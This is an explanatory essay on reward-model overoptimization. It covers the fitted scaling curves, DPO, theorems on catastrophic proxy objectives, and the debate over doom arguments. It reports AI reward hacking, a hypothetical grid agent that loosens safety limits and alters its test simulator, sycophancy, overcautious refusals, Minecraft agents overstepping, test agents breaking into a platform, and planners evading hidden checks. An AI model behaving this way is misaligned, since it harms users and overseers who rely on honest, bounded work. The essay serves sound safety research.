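More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. A reward model that assigns a 50% chance to every comparison has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. After training once on 2,000 comparisons, the proxies had an average loss of 0.686 on held-out comparisons across all sizes.

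The proxies needed more information about the gold model's preferences, which extra training on the same comparisons didn't provide. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons take as many training steps as one pass through 8,000, but they gave a loss of 0.684 and didn't change the gold score after optimization. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially better gold scores.

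Larger proxies didn't get past this threshold much earlier than small ones. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be an artifact of their setup. They also found no neat trend in how a and b depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later proposed a law for the effect of data, in which the achievable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

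Another hypothesis was that two proxies with the same held-out loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. If so, a developer could judge a reward model's robustness before optimizing against it. The evidence for the hypothesis was weak. The researchers also derived a formula for the benefit of collecting new comparisons partway through training, but did not test it.

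### Comparing methods, and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n because each step builds on the changes made by the last. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Both the improvement and the decline after the peak took many more nats than in best-of-n. OpenAI concluded that the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

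The proxy score is a better basis for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. The 2020 summarization team had noticed something similar with human judges, who rated summaries from both methods about equally at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point.

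More surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not give a better answer for each nat the model moved. They trained with penalties of various strengths, using a language model and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, but a developer could have reached the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at any given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

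This is probably the least reliable result in the study. Leo Gao, who discussed the paper on an online forum as leogao, said that the team had seen it fail to hold in other training settings, and that he was less confident in it than in the paper's other results. A reader found it odd because, if the proxy gives different scores to a penalized model and an early-stopped one at the same distance, the two must have learned different behavior, and the gold model just happens to rate them equally. Gao guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to cover the same distance, and that the model finds additional ways to exploit the proxy during those extra steps.

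The reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, already limits how far the model can move from a recent version of itself. This also slows the model's drift from its starting point, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than explicitly penalizing that drift, though the researchers didn't know why.

### What overoptimized answers look like

The paper's appendix shows what happens to the text, which can't be seen in the averages. It follows the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" through a best-of-n run with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

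| n | Highest-scoring answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

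The correct answer appeared in the first ten tries. With 30 tries, the proxy scored a wrong answer higher, and the correct one was never selected again. The later answers are fluent, confident definitions of things with holes in them, and a small reward model could easily score that fluency and confidence as quality.

In the last row, the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge. By the gold reward, this question ends in success, but anyone who knows the riddle would mark the answer wrong. A single question proves little, and Gao and colleagues note that individual questions are much noisier than the average over many. Still, this one shows that the gold model, which stands in for the truth in this experiment, is sometimes wrong.

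The other symptom they mention is that, in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, optimized models gave very long answers even when short ones would have been better. A plausible cause is that longer answers really were better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learned to favor length without learning when an answer is too long. When a reader asked about further trends in the answers, leogao replied that the team hadn't done much analysis of that kind.

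The 2020 summaries show overoptimization more vividly because reinforcement learning had moved the model about 250 nats from its starting point. One Reddit user, aged 28, asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A normally trained model summarized this as a man who would like to get into gymnastics and wonders if he is too old. The overoptimized model's summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The rest included a complaint about harm to his progress, a demand for a change of "policy", and a closing plea for help.

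Nearly every summary from that model followed the same template. The model used "stubbornly postponees" for a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge and for an employee who kept putting off finding a replacement. The misspellings, triple question marks and closing "pls halp" also recurred. The researchers described the summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but noted that they still gave the rough gist of the post.

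Some of this may come from flaws that the team found by testing its reward models directly. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher about two times in three. The 6.7-billion-parameter model made this mistake about one time in four, but it had a bias toward length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model preferred the improved version less than two-thirds of the time, compared with about three-quarters for human judges. Either flaw does little damage while the language model writes ordinary summaries, but under heavy optimization, a small bonus for asking for help could lead it to end every summary with a plea for help.

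Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reported that its models, even the ones people liked, "converged to the longest allowable length". The harm was small because the researchers had capped the length in advance. After they corrected for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 65% of the time, down from 70%.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

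By 2024 many developers had stopped training a separate reward model. The best-known alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. It relies on a known result about the usual training objective, the reward minus β times the KL divergence. The model π that maximizes this objective satisfies:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

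Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The training loss for a reward model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x) ) )

As before, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the rejected one. The language model in effect acts as its own reward model, and an answer's implied reward is how much more likely the model is to produce it than at the start of training.

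Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward network to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, that replace the logarithmic loss with a different function. For each they tried seven values of β, which controls how far the model can drift from its starting point. They used GPT-4's comparisons of the resulting summaries with the human-written ones as the gold score.

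All three methods produced the familiar pattern in which performance rises and then falls. When a low β let the model drift freely, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant and, with IPO, declined little or not at all. Similar trends appeared with a different language model and with a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness.

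Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fit these results surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fit about equally well, and this quadratic is essentially the best-of-n formula. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show which of the two formulas is correct.

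Overoptimization in DPO must have a somewhat different cause than in ordinary RLHF. In RLHF, the model keeps producing new answers during training, and a reward model that has never seen anything like them may score them too highly. DPO doesn't score new answers. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the problem is that the comparisons constrain the model too little. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons. The first answer beats the second in one, and the second beats the first in the other. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the model treats those two answers equally. A model can do this by giving each of them half the time, or by almost always giving the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real language has vastly more unjudged answers than judged ones. In a small artificial task, the researchers confirmed that all three methods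 move probability onto sequences that never appeared in the training data.

They also tried to curb verbosity by adding a term that discourages the model from gaining reward through length alone. The hump remained, and may have become worse. Smaller models, and models that had to stay close to their starting point, relied more heavily on length, which suggests that a model with limited capacity learns the simplest feature associated with winning responses.

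### Limits of the measurements

The greatest weakness of the 2022 study is that a gold reward model stands in for human judgment. The gold model and its proxies have the same architecture and similar training, so they may well share blind spots, and an error they share, such as the pothole answer, doesn't lower the gold score. The experiment also leaves out any mismatch between what the labels reward and what people want. leogao wrote that this mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective. In reply to a reader, he separated it from two other gaps, which are the only ones the experiment measures: a reward model may fail to capture its data, and it may be wrong about answers unlike those in its data.

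People judged the 2020 summaries and GPT-4 judged the 2024 ones. In both cases, ratings rose and then fell as optimization increased, so the general shape of the curve isn't an artifact of using one reward model to grade another. The exact formulas have less support, because no one fitted them to the 2020 human judgments and the 2024 results don't distinguish between them.

Gao and colleagues worked almost entirely in one setting, with mostly default settings for the reinforcement-learning algorithm. They saw visually similar results with WebGPT but didn't publish a full analysis. The largest language model they optimized had 6 billion parameters.

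"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" considered its models too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which the system being trained deliberately manipulates the proxy. Its formulas describe models that come to exploit a reward model's errors without searching for them on purpose. The paper warned that the smooth trends may break down once models can manipulate the proxy deliberately, and advised caution in extending the curves to more capable systems.

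## The view that the curves confirm the classical worry

People who accepted the classical argument before 2022 can read the measured curves as a small demonstration of it. In their view, a system that tries to maximize an imperfect score tends to find the places where the score is too high, whether it is choosing a summary or rearranging matter. The wiki article *Goodhart's Curse*, named after a term Yudkowsky coined, explains why.

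The article starts with auctions. Even if every bidder's estimate of an item's worth is unbiased, the winner probably guessed too high. The same thing happens to an agent that estimates the value of many actions and takes the one with the highest estimate, and it gets worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In the article's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions lose $20 each, and those estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The agent will probably choose one of the bad five, because at least one of their estimates is likely to be far too high.

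The damage depends on how widely the agent searches. With one action of each kind, it picks the bad one 38% of the time and loses about $1.50 on average. With five of each, it picks a bad one about 90% of the time and loses about $17. Choosing at random would lose $5 in both cases, so a little optimization is better than none but more of it is worse, even though every estimate is unbiased.

*The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that optimizing a proxy gains less of the true objective than optimizing the true objective directly, which is true by definition. The second is that the true objective eventually falls, which need not hold for every proxy. So when quality did fall in the experiments, believers in the classical argument were right about something that could have been false.

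They had not worked out when to expect it, though. *Goodhart's Curse* says that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions, and it offers the smile example as a hint. Truly happy people smile more than usual, so the outcome people want scores fairly well on the proxy, even if it contains only about 10⁻³⁰ of the possible smiles. Molecular smiley faces get the top score on the proxy but contain no happiness.

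### Mild failures in weak systems

The failures in these experiments were a wrong answer to a riddle and some unpleasant summaries of Reddit posts. People who hold this view don't count that mildness against the theory, which predicted mild failures in weak systems. Yudkowsky made that prediction six years before the systematic measurements, so it isn't an after-the-fact excuse.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone, gives the reasoning. Developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and then penalizing it, so they have to train and test it at a capability level where mistakes are survivable. A much more capable system has new options and probably new ways of thinking, and these can bring new problems. One is deliberately looking well-behaved to deceive the programmers, which a system can't do until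 it is capable enough. If that problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear even later.

This argument applies fairly strongly to the 2022 experiments. The language models in them could only write answers to prompts, so the most extreme solution available was a strange piece of text. This limited the damage, however wrong the reward model was. A gentle curve under those conditions is weak evidence about a system that can run software or move money.

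### Catastrophe as doing worse than an ignorant policy

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to turn the worry into theorems. In their model, an outcome is a whole course of events, a policy is a complete way of behaving, and the environment determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. The true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, and the proxy reward is the designer's attempt to convey those values. Both are consequentialist: they depend only on what happens, not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes the proxy before knowing the environment. The agent then learns the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

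They define catastrophe using two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network has learned nothing about the world or what anyone wants, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot told to maximize a randomly chosen reward understands the world very well and would rearrange it into something unrecognizable. The first robot does far better by human standards because nearly every setting of its untrained network leaves it on the floor, while the second chooses among all the outcomes it could bring about, most of which are terrible.

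Marklund and colleagues place a safety threshold somewhere between these two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic. The threshold can't be higher than the value of the best uninformed policy, so a catastrophe is always worse than that policy. With the threshold at the top of its range, a system that does slightly more harm than good would count as catastrophic, so a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

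Marklund and colleagues' practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the staff keep running the grid as before. If it acts at random, it will almost never write a change that anyone accepts. Suppose instead that a highly capable agent is rewarded for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages fall while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A designer who foresaw this trick could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

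### How much information a safe objective needs

Their first theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if an agent can maximize it without catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(v, b)

D(v, b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

Here v is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the average true reward from maximizing the best proxy that contains no information, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. It is roughly how much information a designer must convey to pick out a safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

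The remaining term in the theorem, p, is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that an agent that knows the environment would bring it about if it tried, averaged over all the environments the designer thinks possible.

Attainability multiplies the bound because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. In a simple example from Marklund and colleagues, every outcome gets a random label from 1 to a million, then one label is drawn and only the outcomes with that label are attainable. Each outcome therefore has a probability p of one in a million of being attainable. The proxy's top-scoring outcome must be safe in most of the million groups of outcomes that share a label, since any group might be the attainable one. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help with the next, so D applies separately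 to each of the million groups. In effect, the designer needs a contingency plan with 1/p entries.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and attainability is one in a million. Then:

D = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

The minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than a typical phone photo. A comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons, about 36 times as many as in the summarization dataset OpenAI released. Collecting them would be expensive but not prohibitively so, and designers can also draw on the enormous amount of text people have written about what they value.

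The conclusion that a safe objective is out of reach therefore depends on much more extreme numbers:

| Attainability | Baseline 0.01 | Baseline one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 290 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 290 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| One in 10¹⁸ | 290 petabytes | 1.1 exabytes |

Over this range, the requirement is far more sensitive to attainability than to the baseline. Making attainability 1,000 times smaller raises the requirement a thousandfold, while making the baseline 10,000 times smaller raises it less than fourfold, because the requirement depends on the baseline only through its logarithm.

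Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for the coding agent. An outcome there includes every future prompt, data file and log entry, so they estimate that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But the theorem concerns the information needed to find some safe outcome, rather than the length of a full description. If one outcome in a billion were safe, 30 bits would be enough, however long each description was. For D to reach a terabyte in the worked case, the baseline would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That isn't absurd if nearly all conceivable sequences of data are random noise, but nobody has measured either number for a real system.

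### Limited optimization and the measured peak

Another of their theorems, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents that optimize only moderately. The agent maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting policies)

where λ is the optimization pressure and the agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. This is the usual RLHF objective with λ = 1/β. The theorem holds that however small the designer's information budget, there is some proxy within that budget, and some level of pressure, that gives a better result than the uninformed policies. The only condition is that policies which looked equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ.

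The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. At zero pressure, the slope of the true value is that multiple times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. Both are positive, so a slight increase in pressure must raise the true value, though it may do so very little. With a multiple of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, the slope is 0.0004.

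Together, the two theorems imply that true value follows a familiar curve as optimization increases. It starts at the uninformed level and rises under light optimization, but if the proxy contains too little information, full maximization takes it below the safety threshold. An agent of limited capability can therefore achieve higher true value than either an agent that doesn't optimize or one that optimizes completely.

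Goldilocks' Law resembles the measured curves, but only loosely. It guarantees a gain for some proxy, not for every proxy, and unlike the fitted formulas, it doesn't give the peak's location or height. The experiments also started from language models that had already learned a great deal from human text, so they were very different from untrained networks. If an experimenter still treated the starting model as the baseline and set the threshold there, any model that wrote worse summaries than it did at the start would count as a "catastrophe".

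Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data allowed a better peak. The first theorem is compatible with such steady improvement, because a better proxy can raise the peak while still containing far too little information to be safe under full maximization. People who hold this view therefore don't take better peaks alone as evidence that full maximization has become safe.

### Where the theorem is vulnerable

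The first theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other blackout. But developers train reward models because judgments about some cases carry over to others. Marklund and colleagues reply with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

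They argue that this would make little difference to the coding agent. If similar outcomes are always attainable or unattainable together, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Take a group of a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the bound in the worked case stays at 2.3 million bits. If their chances are independent, at least one is attainable 63% of the time, and the bound falls to less than 4 bits. Real outcomes presumably fall between these two cases.

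A broad group of ordinary outcomes is an even greater difficulty. An agent could almost always bring about some version of "no changes to the code, and the staff run the grid as usual". If people value all those versions about equally, attainability is close to one and the minimum falls to a few bits. The theorem then gives no reason to think a safe objective is hard to write, though a low minimum doesn't prove that it is easy.

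The theorem also assumes that the designer specifies the objective once, in advance. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a designer should do better by giving feedback as the agent acts, having it ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and letting it learn people's wishes from its surroundings. This could weaken the bound a great deal, since the attainability factor exists only because the proxy must cover every possible environment beforehand. A designer who could wait to see which outcomes were possible would need only one safe outcome among them, which in the worked case lowers the figure from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3 bits.

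*Goodhart's Curse* argues against this hope. Suppose programmers tell an AI to treat its current goal as an estimate of human values, and to refine that estimate by studying human brains according to some definition. While the AI knows little about brains, it takes protests as evidence and stops when people object. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that, by the definition it was given, people most want heroin. It is no longer uncertain, so it learns nothing from people shouting "stop". Updating corrected the AI's mistakes about the definition but not the programmers' mistake in writing it. This is a good objection to an AI that updates itself by a fixed rule, but it has less force against developers who can still change the rule, as they do when they collect new comparisons and retrain a reward model.

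Finally, the theorem is about an agent that knows its environment and maximizes the proxy. A proof that an objective would be disastrous to maximize doesn't establish that a model trained on it will maximize it. Marklund and colleagues state that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. But developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed weights. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a model isn't explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective, and they leave the question of when it is safe to future work.

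### Whether a mild failure can test the theory

A theory that allows for mild failures now and severe ones later is hard to disprove. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none that can be tested on earlier ones. They have a stake in the dispute because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics believe its work endangers the world. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its claim that training gives AIs alien preferences, but their objection also applies to edge instantiation.

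John Danaher had made a related complaint in *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). Sceptical theists hold that apparent evils may serve a purpose beyond human understanding, so no amount of suffering counts as evidence against God. Similarly, if good behavior in a weak AI is never evidence about a strong one, no number of safety tests passed by a weak AI counts as evidence that a strong one is safe. Danaher thought this could be a reason either to reject the doomsayers' argument or to worry more.

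The objection is only partly right about the measured curves, because how much a result tests a theory depends on what the rival theories predicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that quality has a 90% chance of rising and then falling if the classical theory is true, the same chance if overoptimization is a minor nuisance that developers can fix, and a 20% chance if a well-trained reward model is safe to maximize. Finding the rise and fall multiplies the odds of each of the first two views against the third by 4.5, but leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. The experiments are therefore good evidence for the mechanism that the classical writers described, but almost no evidence about how bad its effects eventually get.

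The same reasoning weakens the main evidence against the worry. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. But Yudkowsky also expected early patches to appear to work.

Barnett and colleagues are more persuasive when they question the sharp line Yudkowsky and Soares draw between a time when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and a time when every safety measure must already work. They compare AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If AI systems spend years at a similar intermediate level, some of their failures will be much worse than a bad summary but still survivable, and developers will find out whether the earlier fixes still work.

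MIRI's essay allows for another test, in which researchers deliberately produce a later problem early, in the laboratory. For this to work, they must foresee all the problems that matter, produce them, and find solutions that still work on the real problems. Yudkowsky thought this "sounds possibly kinda hard", but it does let researchers use the theory to make predictions about existing systems.

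One such prediction is that a more powerful optimizer should find smaller loopholes in the same proxy, but the early measurements give it little support. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model, and both peaked at about the same KL divergence. Larger models did better in the DPO experiments, but a DPO model is its own reward model. A larger one is therefore both a better proxy and a stronger optimizer, and the result can't separate the two effects.

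## The view that the curves soften the classical worry

The same curves support a less worrying interpretation. Moderate optimization of a flawed proxy improved answers before further optimization made them worse. The decline followed a simple formula, better reward models delayed it, and the harm was limited to poor answers. On this view, overoptimization is an ordinary engineering problem, much like the overfitting that machine-learning researchers have managed for decades. Few of the researchers who produced this evidence were trying to answer Yudkowsky, and some share his worry.

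### Light optimization usually helps

The classical argument concerns a system that maximizes its score. Developers can stop long before the maximum, so they only need optimization to improve true quality for long enough to be useful. This happened in the summarization experiments, where moderate training against an imperfect reward model produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls Goodhart's law a useful warning but "not a theorem about every reward model". *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* says that "you can go full speed ahead" if very large errors in the proxy are rare enough.

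But true reward need not rise at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a model with a few possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates outputs that are poor but rare. Optimizing against it raises the true reward to about 0.67, but heavier optimization lowers it to 0.40. Another proxy makes its largest error on an output the model already gives often. A more limited optimizer, which can shift the model only along one fixed feature, ends at a true reward of 0.60 with the first proxy but falls to 0.04 with the second. Light optimization seldom produces the rare outputs that the first proxy overrates, but it makes a common bad output more common from the start.

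*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports what looks like a real case from reinforcement learning on legal questions. The table shows three early checkpoints in a run of 476 steps.

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.09 | 33% |

At step 45 the model had moved less than 0.01 nats from its starting point, whereas quality in OpenAI's experiments usually peaked at around 10 nats. Each accuracy figure is uncertain by about five points, but accuracy kept falling, and by the end of training it had dropped by 43 percentage points on a larger set of 320 questions. The answers had also grown by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. A developer therefore has to check in each new setting whether optimization helps before it harms, even though that pattern is common.

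### Failures that amount to poor answers

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF Book, says that overoptimized chat models used stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", hedged, apologized too much and flattered the user. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process because it took the request as a threat to a living being. Lambert blames such refusals mostly on an overcautious period in the industry rather than on the training method, and notes that the problem faded quickly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the accompanying textbook, adds that too much training can make a model feel verbose, sycophantic or rigid even without measurable reward hacking.

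The most serious case in Lambert's lecture is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made the model endorse almost anything users said. When one user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update after three days, which fits the calmer view, but the failure to catch the problem before release doesn't. The training run had looked healthy, offline benchmarks were good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release.

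Jeremy Gillen, a former member of a MIRI research team, addressed edge instantiation most directly, writing in the discussion under his 2025 post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* that language models in their current form "don't really cause Edge Instantiation problems". He tentatively attributed this to their many internal tendencies toward normal behavior. A model trained on human text starts out giving most of its probability to things a person might write, which strongly biases it against bizarre solutions.

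Gillen's remark supports the calmer view, but he is not generally optimistic about powerful AI. A year earlier he had published an essay arguing that, without fundamental advances, catastrophe is the default result of training it, and he doubted that his remark would hold for a system creative enough to find truly unusual plans. Another participant then offered counterexamples from the video game Minecraft. When someone asked a Claude Sonnet agent to collect wood, it took the wood from a person's house. When someone asked it to protect a player, it kept teleporting to the player and building walls around them, which kept out the monsters but also stopped the player from doing anything else. Gillen thought the first case might just show that the agent perceived its surroundings poorly. He otherwise accepted the point and said he would count such agents, at least to some extent, among the creative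 systems he had excluded.

The wall around the player is a small but recognizable edge instantiation. It makes the player safer but takes away all of the player's freedom, which the request didn't mention. Agents have since done worse things outside games. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The comparison with overfitting

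A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new examples of the same task. Performance on new examples can rise and then fall during training, just as the gold reward does. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the true objective includes doing well on examples outside that sample.

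If the comparison holds, developers already know the remedies: more data, a held-out test set, early stopping, and regularization (penalizing complicated or unusual solutions). Some research treats the two problems together. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) studies "reward overfitting" alongside overoptimization and, in a simple setting, derives the path of the true reward from the mismatch between the learned and true rewards. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), which models a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, compares progress on the training reward and a held-out reward. In a healthy run, both approach their limits at the same rate, so the size of any lag in the held-out reward measures reward hacking.

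Lambert rejects the comparison with overfitting. In overfitting, he points out, the training score and the held-out score measure the same task on different data. An overoptimized model gets better at the proxy, even on prompts it has never seen, but the proxy no longer matches what users want. He calls this "a measurement/metric problem" rather than a problem of generalization. A held-out set scored by the same flawed reward model can't reveal the flaw, because a language model that had learned to exploit it on every prompt would score as well on held-out prompts as on training prompts.

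Each account is right about a different part of the process. A reward model trained on too few comparisons overfits or fails to learn, and more comparisons help. But if the people making the comparisons prefer flattery, more comparisons from them make the reward model reproduce that preference more accurately.

Regularization has a similar limit. When a reader suggested it might be the general solution to Goodhart's law, leogao answered that it probably helps a lot but fails when the simplest rule that fits the data is a bad one. "Give answers that look right to the rater" may well be simpler than "give answers that are right", in which case a penalty on complexity would favor the wrong rule.

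Gillen proposed a version of the held-out test that avoids Lambert's objection, because the held-out part measures something different from the target. The designer describes the goal in many overlapping ways and hides some of them from the optimizer. For example, the stated goal might be hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes. The hidden checks might be that the building uses a normal amount of water and energy, the number of people in the house stays the same, and the coffee comes from the cupboard. A plan that meets the stated goal but fails a hidden check shows that the stated goal has a loophole.

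He named two ways this could go wrong. A designer who keeps rewording the goal until a plan passes has in effect trained on the hidden checks. And a planner that knows about the checks will look for ways around them. This second failure doesn't occur in ordinary overfitting, since a model fitted to photographs doesn't try to find out which ones are in the test set.

### Forecasting the decline

Danger is easier to manage when people can see it coming. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n correctly predicted gold scores at levels of optimization they had not yet tried. They also used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during the run. If the total distance d consists of k equal rounds, the gold score becomes:

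R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at k times its old distance, and the gold score there is also k times as high. Four rounds would quadruple the best achievable gain, because each round repeats the early part of the curve, where the gold score rises. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues warned that it can hold only up to some number of rounds.

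In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast reward hacking before training begins. They trained Qwen3 language models on programming exercises that contained known loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited one. For each exercise, their simulator tracks the probability that an answer is correct, a hack or something else, without modelling the network itself. At each simulated step it draws some answers from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities using rules learned from real training runs.

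The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then used it to predict the onset for eight new training recipes on a model with 4 billion parameters, and checked the predictions against ten real runs of each recipe. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating the median from five real runs of each recipe gave an error of 23.5%, because runs of the same recipe differ so much. The simulator also helped the researchers find an order for the exercises that let the model train almost twice as long before hacking took over.

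This is the strongest evidence that developers can predict the decline, and it extends to a larger model. But the loopholes were known and detectable, and the small and large models trained on exercises from the same pool. The simulator can predict when a model will adopt a type of trick that researchers have already listed, but it can't predict a trick that only a more capable model would find, which is the case the classical theory is about. Deng and colleagues themselves cite the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that developers can't expect to close every loophole in advance.

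A predictable failure can still be severe. Gao and colleagues' formulas imply that true reward falls without limit as optimization continues. Wang and colleagues accept that the gap between proxy and truth grows predictably, yet they treat its persistence across training methods as a link to strategic misalignment.

### How far more comparisons can push back the peak

The last argument for this view is that better reward models delay the decline. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models aren't always feasible, because developers generally build them from extensively pretrained language models. The remaining option is to train on more data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) asks whether overoptimization comes from too little information in the comparisons or from a poor algorithm. A better algorithm could fix only the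 second problem.

Aouad and colleagues derived a limit that applies to every algorithm. In their model, each possible answer has a true value drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A judge compares M pairs of answers. Then a prompt arrives, and each answer is relevant to it with probability p. The policy sees the comparisons and the prompt and picks a relevant answer, but it can move at most K nats from a starting policy that ignores quality. Its gain is the average true value of its picks, minus the average for the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues proved that:

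gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

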